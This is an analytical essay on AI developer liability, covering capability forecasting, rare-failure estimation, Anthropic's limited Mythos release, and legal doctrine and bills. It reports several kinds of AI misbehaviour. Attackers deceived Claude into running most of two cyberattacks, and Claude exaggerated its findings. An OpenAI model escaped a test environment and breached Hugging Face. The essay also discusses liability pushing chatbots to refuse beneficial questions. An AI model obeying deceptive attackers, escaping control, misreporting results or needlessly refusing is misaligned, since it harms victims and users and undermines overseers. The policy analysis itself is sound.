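Forecasts of AI progress in general had a similar bias. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. AI experts did better than the public but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that progress on software tasks was very fast and that models' abilities were getting harder to measure.

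Mythos Preview was already hard to measure because it completed AISI's six longest tasks every time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that no public test of exploit development was hard enough for the model when Anthropic announced it. Researchers released two harder tests within weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, estimates that the company's progress across many skills had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the starting date. It attributes part of the uncertainty to a shortage of difficult tests.

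A forecaster can try to predict whether a kind of capability will appear, when it will appear and how strong it will be. Well before 2026, people could predict that AI would learn to attack software. AISI had tested for this skill since 2023, so a developer could hardly claim in 2026 that the danger was unforeseeable. Forecasts of when AI would reach a given level of the skill were wrong by months. The strength of a particular model was hardest to predict, and even after training, developers could measure it only as well as their tests allowed.

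Foreseeability depends on the kind of harm, so a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody predicted the year it would occur. Because forecasts have been wrong about the timing and strength of new capabilities, a careful developer can't safely skip a test just because the forecast looks reassuring.

Whether a risk counts as undiscoverable depends on the stage of development as well as the date. Nobody could have known before training how good Mythos Preview would be, but ordinary tests of the finished model revealed it before wide release, so the danger was discoverable for the purposes of liability.

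Testing before release does not cover harm during development. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, the first time it had run such a check. Even so, early internal versions occasionally took actions that Anthropic considered clearly unacceptable, and the company found late in the process that mistakes in its evaluations could have led it to underestimate the model.

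### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Skill tests measure what a model can do at its best. Developers also need to know how often it will do something harmful in ordinary use, which may be once in a million conversations. The rare side effect of the swine flu vaccine posed a similar problem. AI developers have an advantage over vaccine makers because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly.

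Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this advantage. They give each test question an *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few questions where this probability is highest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it approximately follows

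−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ,

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *Q*(100) is 1 in 10,000 and *Q*(1,000) is 1 in 1,000. The left-hand side shrinks by a quarter between those two points and by another quarter each further time *n* grows tenfold, so *Q*(100,000) is about 1 in 50. The developer can predict that a question this risky will turn up among 100,000 users' questions, even if it has never seen the model give a harmful answer.

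One set of experiments used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That is impressive for such a small sample, but a tenfold error can still lead to a bad decision. In the earlier four-use example, a firm that estimated a 0.2 probability as 0.02 would have skipped a worthwhile precaution.

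The forecasts also assume that test questions resemble the ones people will ask in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, remove identifying details and have a new model write the next reply. Counting the bad replies gave useful estimates of how often the new model would misbehave after release. The new model was also less likely than in traditional evaluations to behave as if it were being tested. The method still worked with public collections of conversations, so outsiders could use it.

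*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this simulation becomes imprecise for very rare events. The paper's method instead searches for the questions that cause severe behaviour and then estimates how common they are. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some questions produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts, and estimated such probabilities with 5 percent of the samples that simply repeating the questions would need.

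These methods move some risks from "learnable only from use" to "discoverable at a cost", so a developer will find it harder to argue that only mass use could have revealed a rare failure. But most of the methods need someone to specify the behaviour first. Those methods could have estimated how often a model would flatter its users, but not how often it would do something nobody had thought of. Replaying old conversations is more open-ended, since reviewers can read the replies for surprises, but it may reveal little about a new skill because users had no reason to ask an older model for something it couldn't do.

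### Limited release as a choice of activity level

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These organisations could use it only for security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic explained that it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

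Zvi's *Claude Mythos* compares this with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI did not know what effects GPT-2 would have, and the model turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger it had found in testing.

A limited release lowers the activity level. The model is no safer in itself, but fewer people use it, and the developer can choose the people whose use does the most good for the risk. An example with invented numbers shows how liability could affect this choice:

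| Who gets access | Developer's income | Benefit to others | Expected harm | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of critical software | 5 | 40 | 2 | 43 |
| Other vetted security staff | 10 | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| The public, without safeguards | 60 | 30 | 150 | −60 |
| The public, with risky uses blocked | 50 | 25 | 15 | 60 |

A developer that expects to pay for none of the harm will sell the model to everyone without safeguards. Under strict liability, it will keep the model from the public until it can block risky uses. But it will also refuse to sell to the vetted security staff, because those sales would bring in 10 and cost it 12 in damages. Society would gain from their work, so this is another case of uncaptured benefits.

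Negligence may handle activity levels better here than it usually does, because a court can see whom a developer gave access to and what the test results were beforehand. The court could therefore find an unrestricted release careless but a release to vetted staff reasonable.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to Mythos Preview for about 150 more organisations. Later that month, the company released a successor as Fable 5, a public version that blocked risky security work, and Mythos 5, a version for trusted partners that did not. Less than three weeks before that release, Anthropic had written in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such models. By the time of the release, it judged that its new safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

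A later version, Fable 5.1, let everyone search source code for flaws but still blocked riskier uses, according to Anthropic. In October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Releasing in stages gave the company a chance to learn from a smaller group of users first at each step.

Holding back a model also gives defenders time, but only until other developers catch up. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a limited release of a similar model. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The benefit of the delay therefore depends on how much defenders achieve before then.

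Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, gives some idea of what they achieved:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those, so the main obstacle was the human work of checking and fixing. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own software could move faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

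Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The security firm VulnCheck could find only 202 fixed flaws in September. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only after giving maintainers time to repair it, which may explain part of the gap. The delay is a sensible precaution, but it makes the benefits of Project Glasswing hard for outsiders to check.

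### Did liability play a part?

In its announcement and its account of the release decision, Anthropic says it limited access because of the danger of misuse, and it does not mention liability. Regulation is more visible, since for compliance purposes the company uses a definition of catastrophic risk that includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The lack of any mention of liability is only weak evidence, because a company has little reason to publish its lawyers' advice. Anthropic also had other reasons to be careful, including its reputation and its discussions with the US government about the model. A dramatic warning can also be good publicity, and some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger.

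Anthropic could have avoided most claims by keeping the model to itself, so fear of lawsuits alone does not easily explain its offer of free use. Liability would better explain the offer if the company expected the repairs to reduce claims after a wider release, but it did not give this as a reason.

Project Glasswing therefore shows that a developer can respond to a dangerous test result by limiting its activity, but it gives no visible evidence that liability causes developers to do so. Liability would matter more for a developer that had the same test results but cared less about its reputation. Even strict liability would give that developer much less reason to hold back if the possible harm far exceeded its assets, or if courts blamed only the attackers who misused its model.

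## Cyberattacks run with AI agents, foreseeable in kind but not in detail

Before Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, attackers had used the company's less capable models to break into real organisations. Anthropic described two such campaigns in 2025, both involving Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude works as an *agent*, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It was easy to predict that someone would misuse such a tool, but much harder to predict how. The result of a negligence case can depend on how much of that detail the court thinks the developer should have foreseen.

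### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Claude did much of the technical work, helped decide which data to steal, and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) concludes that AI had allowed one person to have the impact of a whole criminal team.

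In mid-September, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group had carried it out. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the rest. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. In both campaigns, the attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

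| | Data extortion | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | At least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions | About 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
| Known results | Stolen personal and financial data, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000 | A handful of successful break-ins |
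| The model's share of the work | Much of the technical work and some of the strategy (Anthropic gave no percentage) | 80 to 90 percent |
| How Anthropic noticed | It did not explain | The sustained activity triggered its detection systems |
| What Anthropic changed | Banned the accounts, began building an automated screening tool for this kind of activity, and added a detection method | Banned the accounts, improved its screening tools, and began work on earlier detection |

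Such misuse was not rare. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, though many of these cases were probably much less serious.

### What people had predicted

The general danger was public knowledge before either campaign came to light. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that AI tools would help a wider range of governments and other groups break into computer systems. In August, after the extortion case, Anthropic wrote that it expected similar attacks to become more common, and a few weeks later it detected the espionage campaign.

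The extortion case was new in how much one criminal left to the model, including decisions about strategy, and the espionage case was new in how little work humans did. Anthropic said it had predicted that these abilities would keep growing, but that what stood out was how quickly attackers had used them on a large scale. The deception was only partly new, since people had for years been telling chatbots false stories to get around their rules.

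The danger was discoverable before release, but its scale could largely be learned only from use. A developer could have paid security professionals to try to misuse the agent against a simulated network, at a cost that a large developer could easily afford. That would probably have shown that people could mislead the model and roughly how much of an attack it could carry out. But the exercise could not have shown how many attackers would try or whom they would target.

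In November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that this might not last. Agency officials thought ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

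Two details in these reports affect the case for holding developers liable. First, many of the attackers used cheap open models, which they can run on their own computers, so the developers can't watch for misuse or ban the people responsible the way Anthropic did in 2025. Second, the victims could have prevented most of the attacks themselves, so strict liability would need the defence Shavell recommended for cases where the victim was careless.

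### How broadly should a court describe the harm?

Suppose a criminal uses an agent to attack a hospital, the hospital's systems fail, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late. Her family sues the developer for negligence. The family's lawyers will say that anyone could have foreseen criminals using the agent to attack hospitals. The developer's lawyers will say that nobody could have foreseen this particular deception, which led this model to disable these systems. (The real victims in 2025 mostly lost data and money, as far as Anthropic's accounts show. They would face another obstacle, because American courts usually reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial losses.)

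The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her death. The causal link must also be close enough for liability to be fair. Lawyers call this requirement *proximate cause*. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause, and describe the harm differently for each.

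A jury deciding whether there was a breach considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the exact injury was foreseeable. For example, two people who drive home equally drunk are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers.

To decide proximate cause, the jury considers whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can fail because the sequence of events was too unexpected, but courts have accepted some very odd sequences. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a railway engine ran around a circular track after one collision and injured a passenger in a second collision, and the court treated the injury as foreseeable. A claim is more likely to fail if the harm is of a different type from the one that made the conduct careless. In a standard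 example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he isn't liable for her broken toe.

A judge decides whether there was a duty, and states differ most on this question. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage, but most other states do. Abungu cites a study in which the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi found that most courts examined the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently looked at the general range of harm the defendant's conduct had created. A judge who describes the harm narrowly may therefore dismiss the family's claim before a jury hears any evidence about the developer's precautions.

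### When someone else commits the crime

The family's claim is harder because a criminal carried out the attack. American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, and a deliberate crime can break the causal link between an earlier careless act and an injury. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, however, the crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant in a hallway because the landlord had let security decline while crime in the building was rising.

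The California Supreme Court took a much narrower view of foreseeability in *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004). A man deliberately drove his car through a chain-link fence into a playground, killing two children. The parents argued that the fence should have been strong enough to stop a car, whatever the driver's motive. The court held that a deliberate attack on the children was unforeseeable and that the childcare centre had no duty to prevent it. An AI developer could argue the same about an unusual attack, but it would have trouble calling criminal misuse unforeseeable after reporting earlier cases itself.

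Even a foreseeable crime does not always create a duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, though gun makers know that criminals use guns to shoot people. A key consideration for the court was whether the defendant's relationship with the criminal or the victim put the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm.

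That reasoning supports a duty for a developer that runs an agent on its own servers. It deals with the attacker throughout the attack and can look for suspicious activity and close the account. The developer of an open model is more like a gun maker, because it has no contact with the user after release. The comparison isn't exact, since the developer can test the model for dangerous skills first and decide whether to release it. But if courts followed the comparison, developers could reduce their liability by giving up control, which is also a weakness of the new European directive.

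### Is unpredictability a design choice?

Abungu thinks judges should not let developers escape a duty of care by arguing that an agent's behaviour was unpredictable. He contends that the unpredictability results from the developer's own decisions. His argument covers only personal injury claims involving agents that work with little or no human oversight.

Abungu bases this on *abstraction*, the engineering practice of describing a component by its inputs, its outputs and how they are related. The designer of a coffee machine, for instance, specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and leaves out where the beans come from. AI developers leave out much more. They give a model a goal and let it find its own way to reach it, which makes the model more capable but its behaviour harder to explain. They could use simpler methods, such as decision trees, whose reasoning people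 can follow. He concludes that developers who give up predictability for better performance should bear more of the consequences.

He answers the objection that the whole industry uses these methods by saying that courts have often found common practice careless. He also argues that research into how models work does not excuse their developers, because it is mostly an attempt to repair the effects of the developers' earlier choices.

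This is a fair reason to reject unpredictability as a complete excuse, but it doesn't show that developers were careless. Nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can do what a modern coding agent does, so a developer's choice is often whether to build and sell the agent at all. That is a choice of activity level, which courts rarely judge under negligence. Some scholars have therefore proposed strict liability for misuse.

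Abungu's argument also fits the 2025 campaigns less well than it fits accidents. In one of his examples, an agent that controls household devices turns on a stove at night and starts a fire. The agent's unpredictability causes the injury in that case. The attackers in 2025 deliberately directed Claude towards a harmful goal, and a developer could have measured much of the skill they relied on.

Courts can more easily judge a developer's choices about research before release. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that whether harm from AI is foreseeable depends largely on how carefully developers study their systems, and that they currently have little incentive to do so. She proposes that regulators require testing and publication of the results, which courts could then use to decide what each party should have foreseen. This would reduce the advantage developers gain from ignorance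 when negligence depends on what they knew.

### A category that covers everything

Abungu proposes that courts treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure people through "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse". It is hard to think of an injury by an agent that would not fit one of these, so almost every injured person could show that the developer owed them a duty.

That is acceptable at the duty stage. Drivers owe a duty of care to other people on the road, and courts recognise that duty without requiring an injured pedestrian to prove that her particular accident was foreseeable. Abungu would still let juries examine the details when they decide breach and proximate cause. In states that now examine the particular injury at the duty stage, his proposal would mainly stop judges from dismissing claims too early. But it would not by itself resolve the concern in *Hamilton*,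 which was about the defendant's relationship to the crime.

The same broad category would be a poor guide to breach, because it says nothing about what the developer should have done:

| Description of the harm | Foreseeable by September 2025? | What the developer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| An agent will somehow contribute to an injury | Yes | Take general precautions or not release agents |
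| Attackers will use an agent to break into organisations | Yes | Test how easily people can misuse it, monitor accounts and ban attackers |
| Attackers will mislead an agent about the purpose of its work | Probably | Look for harmful patterns over time as well as in single requests |
| One group will use a particular false story against 30 particular targets | No | Nothing specific |

A better approach is to match the description of the risk to the precaution that the injured person says was missing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer expects attackers to cause $10 million of harm a year with its agent. General monitoring costs $2 million and would prevent 40 percent of the harm, or $4 million. The developer should therefore monitor, even if it can't predict the attackers' methods.

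A more specialised detector might cost $1 million and prevent $5 million in harm if attackers used one particular deception. If the developer sees a 10 percent chance that they will use it, the detector's expected benefit is $500,000, so it is reasonable not to build it. After a campaign that uses the deception, the chance may rise to 60 percent. The expected benefit is then $3 million, and not building the detector would be careless.

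A court that looks at each precaution separately finds that, before the first campaign, the developer should have had the monitoring but could not be expected to have the detector. A court that considered only whether misuse was foreseeable might find the developer careless for lacking either precaution, while one that considered only whether the particular deception was foreseeable might excuse the lack of both.

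The family would still have to prove that monitoring would probably have stopped the attack, which is difficult if monitoring prevents only 40 percent of the harm. The developer's records could help if they show that the attack continued for weeks, because monitoring would have been more likely to catch a long attack. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign through its sustained activity.

### California's "foreseeable and material risk"

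California's SB 53, a 2025 frontier AI safety law, also relies on foreseeability. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not decide who must compensate victims.

It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things:

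- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These categories are much narrower than Abungu's, because they specify both the kind of conduct and the amount of harm. They are still broad enough that a developer can't ignore autonomous cyberattacks just because it doesn't know which method attackers will use. But an undiscoverable danger may fall outside the definition. The law also doesn't define "foreseeable", so a developer that has done little research might argue that it had nothing to foresee. If the word included what the developer should have found out, the developer would no longer benefit from not looking.

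The 2025 campaigns happened before the law took effect in January 2026, and they probably would not have met the definition anyway. Nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests damage close to $1 billion. People also made an estimated four to six important decisions in each espionage operation, which may count as meaningful oversight. A cyberattack that people closely directed could therefore do $2 billion in damage and still fall outside the definition.

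The law could nevertheless help people who sue for negligence. A developer that has published a plan for dealing with autonomous cyberattacks can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen one. Plaintiffs could also compare the precautions in the plan with those the developer actually took.

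## Proposals to make frontier developers strictly liable

California's SB 53 leaves compensation to other laws. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any US state could adopt. It would make developers pay the victims of a catastrophe, however careful the developers had been.

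### The model bill

The bill applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that develop or control a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one that can handle at least two kinds of cognitive task and could cause a catastrophe. It exempts cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that build on another company's model, though people could still sue them under other laws.

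Any of the following counts as catastrophic harm:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill is broader than its title suggests because it counts deaths and injuries that come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A chatbot with 500 million users would reach the threshold if it caused one death a year for every five million users, a rate too low for any trial of feasible size to detect.

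Under the bill, a developer would be liable regardless of fault, and could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill has no equivalent of the European development risks defence, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers would have to pay for harm even if no research could have revealed the danger.

The bill is more lenient towards developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that other people need to run and modify it. These developers would owe damages only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm in the five years after release. This may be fair, since they can't control what others do with the model. But it gives a developer worried about unknown dangers a reason to publish the weights, after which it can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. The new European directive has the same weakness.

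The rules on causation could also make foreseeability relevant again. The bill exempts a developer from liability if its contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause, and courts often decide proximate cause by comparing the injury with the foreseeable risk. A developer could argue that a completely unexpected kind of disaster falls outside that risk. A court would probably be reluctant to agree, because the argument resembles the excuse that the model acted unexpectedly.

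### Other bills

A model bill has no legal force until a state enacts it. California has enacted a similar provision, Assembly Bill 316, which stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. But injured people there must still prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, proposed in 2025, would go further. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI developers, helped design the bill and explains it in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025). In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities and hide the evidence. The bill would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen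 it. The victims would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers instead. OpenAI supported the bill in April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would escape liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A company that carelessly skips a useful test is often not reckless, so the bill could excuse harm from discoverable dangers as well as undiscoverable ones.

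The AI LEAD Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let injured people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous?

The model bill would declare frontier AI development an *abnormally dangerous activity*, the category under which American courts already impose strict liability for blasting. Courts could also do so without a new law. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The previous Restatement made common usage one of six factors for courts to weigh.

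The foreseeability test concerns the danger of the activity, not the details of each accident. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of blasting. A blaster can foresee that debris might land in an unexpected place without knowing where. A developer may similarly foresee that a powerful model could do serious damage without knowing how. The test therefore does not necessarily exclude the dangers that most worry supporters of strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), for example, justified strict liability on the grounds that the most advanced systems pose risks that "cannot be anticipated".

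The condition about common usage is harder to justify. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly not common, because it takes enormous computing resources. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, expects this argument to weaken soon, as many more developers, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous abilities.

Shavell argued in a 2018 article that restricting strict liability to uncommon activities is mistaken. The activity-level argument for strict liability applies however many people engage in the activity. If each careful user of a technology still causes 10 units of expected harm, ten users cause 100 and a thousand cause 10,000. A rule that drops strict liability once an activity becomes common therefore drops it when the total harm is greatest. The restriction could be defended on the ground that common activities often have large benefits that the people engaged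 in them don't capture, but Shavell would deal with those through subsidies.

Courts have also generally refused to apply the category to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. A court might therefore accept strict liability more readily for harm a model causes on its own than for harm criminals cause by misusing it.

An incident in July 2026 fits the first description. An OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Porcaro notes that OpenAI took almost a week to realise it was responsible, and that several other services were also breached. The reported thefts were fairly harmless, consisting of answers to a hacking test. Another obstacle to strict liability here is that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical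 injury or property damage, not data theft.

### Can negligence reach a danger that nobody can prevent?

Weil's main argument is that courts will judge AI developers as narrowly as they judge drivers. Courts examine how carefully someone drove, but not whether they should have made the trip. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a model at all. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil says that negligence liability does not reach "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", because no court can name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

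Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm even when it was not negligent. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds that it would encourage developers to invent new precautions, whereas negligence liability only encourages them to adopt established ones.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if a substantial danger remains. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, a judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan thinks that courts tolerate needless car trips because society accepts them, but that society has not accepted the release of dangerous AI in the same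 way.

He also reports finding no case in which a developer defended dangerous behaviour by a model as impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the *Raine* case. This is only weak evidence of how a court would treat the argument, because the early lawsuits mostly concern familiar dangers such as suicide, which a developer could not convincingly have called unpredictable.

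An example with invented numbers shows the extent to which Ramakrishnan's reply holds. A developer has taken every known precaution and can release its model widely or to a limited group. A wide release would be worth $100 million to the developer and would cause $80 million in expected harm. A limited release would be worth $60 million and would cause $20 million in expected harm. The limited release is better for society by $20 million, because its net benefit is $40 million rather than $20 million.

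Under strict liability, the developer chooses the limited release, which leaves it with $40 million instead of $20 million. Under negligence, the result depends on what the court asks. The developer releases the model widely and owes nothing if the court checks only for established precautions, as Weil expects, or asks whether the wide release did more good than harm. The court will find the wide release careless only if it compares the two releases and sees that the wider one added $60 million in harm and $40 million in benefits.

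Courts can make such comparisons, so Weil overstates the limits of negligence. But they require estimating the harm from each release, which is hard when no test can measure the danger. A strictly liable developer still has to estimate the harm, but the court doesn't have to review that estimate. Ramakrishnan's argument also requires some sign that the remaining danger was substantial, because a release is not negligent if nobody had reason to suspect such a danger.

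### Benefits that the developer can't charge for

Ramakrishnan's second objection is that strict liability discourages useful activities whose benefits go largely to other people. His example is a model that teaches programming so well that one beginner learns enough to steal from a digital wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should have to pay for the theft.

The problem affects individual answers as well as decisions to release a model. Suppose that answering a question about medicine doses earns a developer 1 cent and gives the user and others a further benefit worth 9 cents, but causes expected harm of 3 cents. Society gains a net 7 cents from each answer. A strictly liable developer would lose 2 cents, so it has the model refuse. Under negligence, it can answer without paying for the harm, if courts recognise that answering was reasonable.

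Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not help, because the developer could take the money and still save 2 cents on each question it refused. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 cents per answer would work, but the government would need to know the value of every kind of answer, and no government is likely to run such a scheme.

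This is a strong objection to strict liability for every harm that a model contributes to. It is weaker against the model bill, which would not cover a single theft by a student programmer. But the bill could cover a medical chatbot, because it counts harm over twelve months. Suppose a chatbot prevents 5,000 deaths in a year and causes 100. The developer would be strictly liable for the 100 deaths, with no credit for the 5,000. If the developer expected to be close to the threshold, it could avoid strict liability by making the chatbot refuse enough questions that it caused only 99 deaths, even if many more people died as a result.

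Ramakrishnan would also reject strict liability limited to abnormally dangerous abilities. He doubts that courts could draw clear lines between attacking a power grid, finding flaws in complex software and finding flaws in simple software. The bill largely avoids this problem by making liability depend on how much harm occurred. He also objects that releasing a model with hacking skills may help defenders more than attackers. This objection still applies to the bill, because a developer would have to pay for a catastrophic attack even if the release had prevented several others.

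### Does liability discourage investigation?

In Shavell's model, strict liability leads a firm to run every worthwhile test. Ramakrishnan's third objection is that test results also become evidence. They can help injured people prove that the AI model caused their injuries, and they can show that the developer knew of the danger. Proof that the developer knew may lead to *punitive damages*, which are awards above the victim's loss that punish the defendant.

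The original testing example shows how this changes the incentive. Under strict liability, the test lowers the firm's total expected cost from 20 to 14, including 4 for the test itself. Now suppose that victims can prove causation only half the time without the test, but that the test records would let them prove it every time. The firm's expected cost without the test is then 10, which is less than 14, so it skips the test. It will run the test only if victims could prove causation at least 70 percent of the time without it. Under negligence judged by what the firm should have known, the firm's total expected cost with the test is 10, so the threshold is 50 percent.

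How a developer releases a model can also affect the evidence. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have records of an attacker using it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability and negligence both give developers a reason to publish the weights, the riskier form of release, because doing so makes harm harder to trace to them. Under negligence, however, they must also consider that a court may find the choice careless.

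Weil points out that negligence has its own problem with causation. If a developer failed to run a test, an injured person must show that the test would have prevented the injury. As with the indirect tests for infected blood, a strict reading of this requirement excuses a developer from running any test that would probably have missed the danger.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crewman fell overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain made no attempt to rescue him. An appeals court awarded full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved him. Courts could treat a skipped safety test similarly. This would help with dangers that are hard to detect, but not with dangers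 that no test could detect, because running the test would have made no difference.

Ramakrishnan proposes a *behavioural malfunction* rule to make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer had been careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could recognise a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or whether it violated clear expectations of safety. He also mentions comparing the behaviour with what the developer intended.

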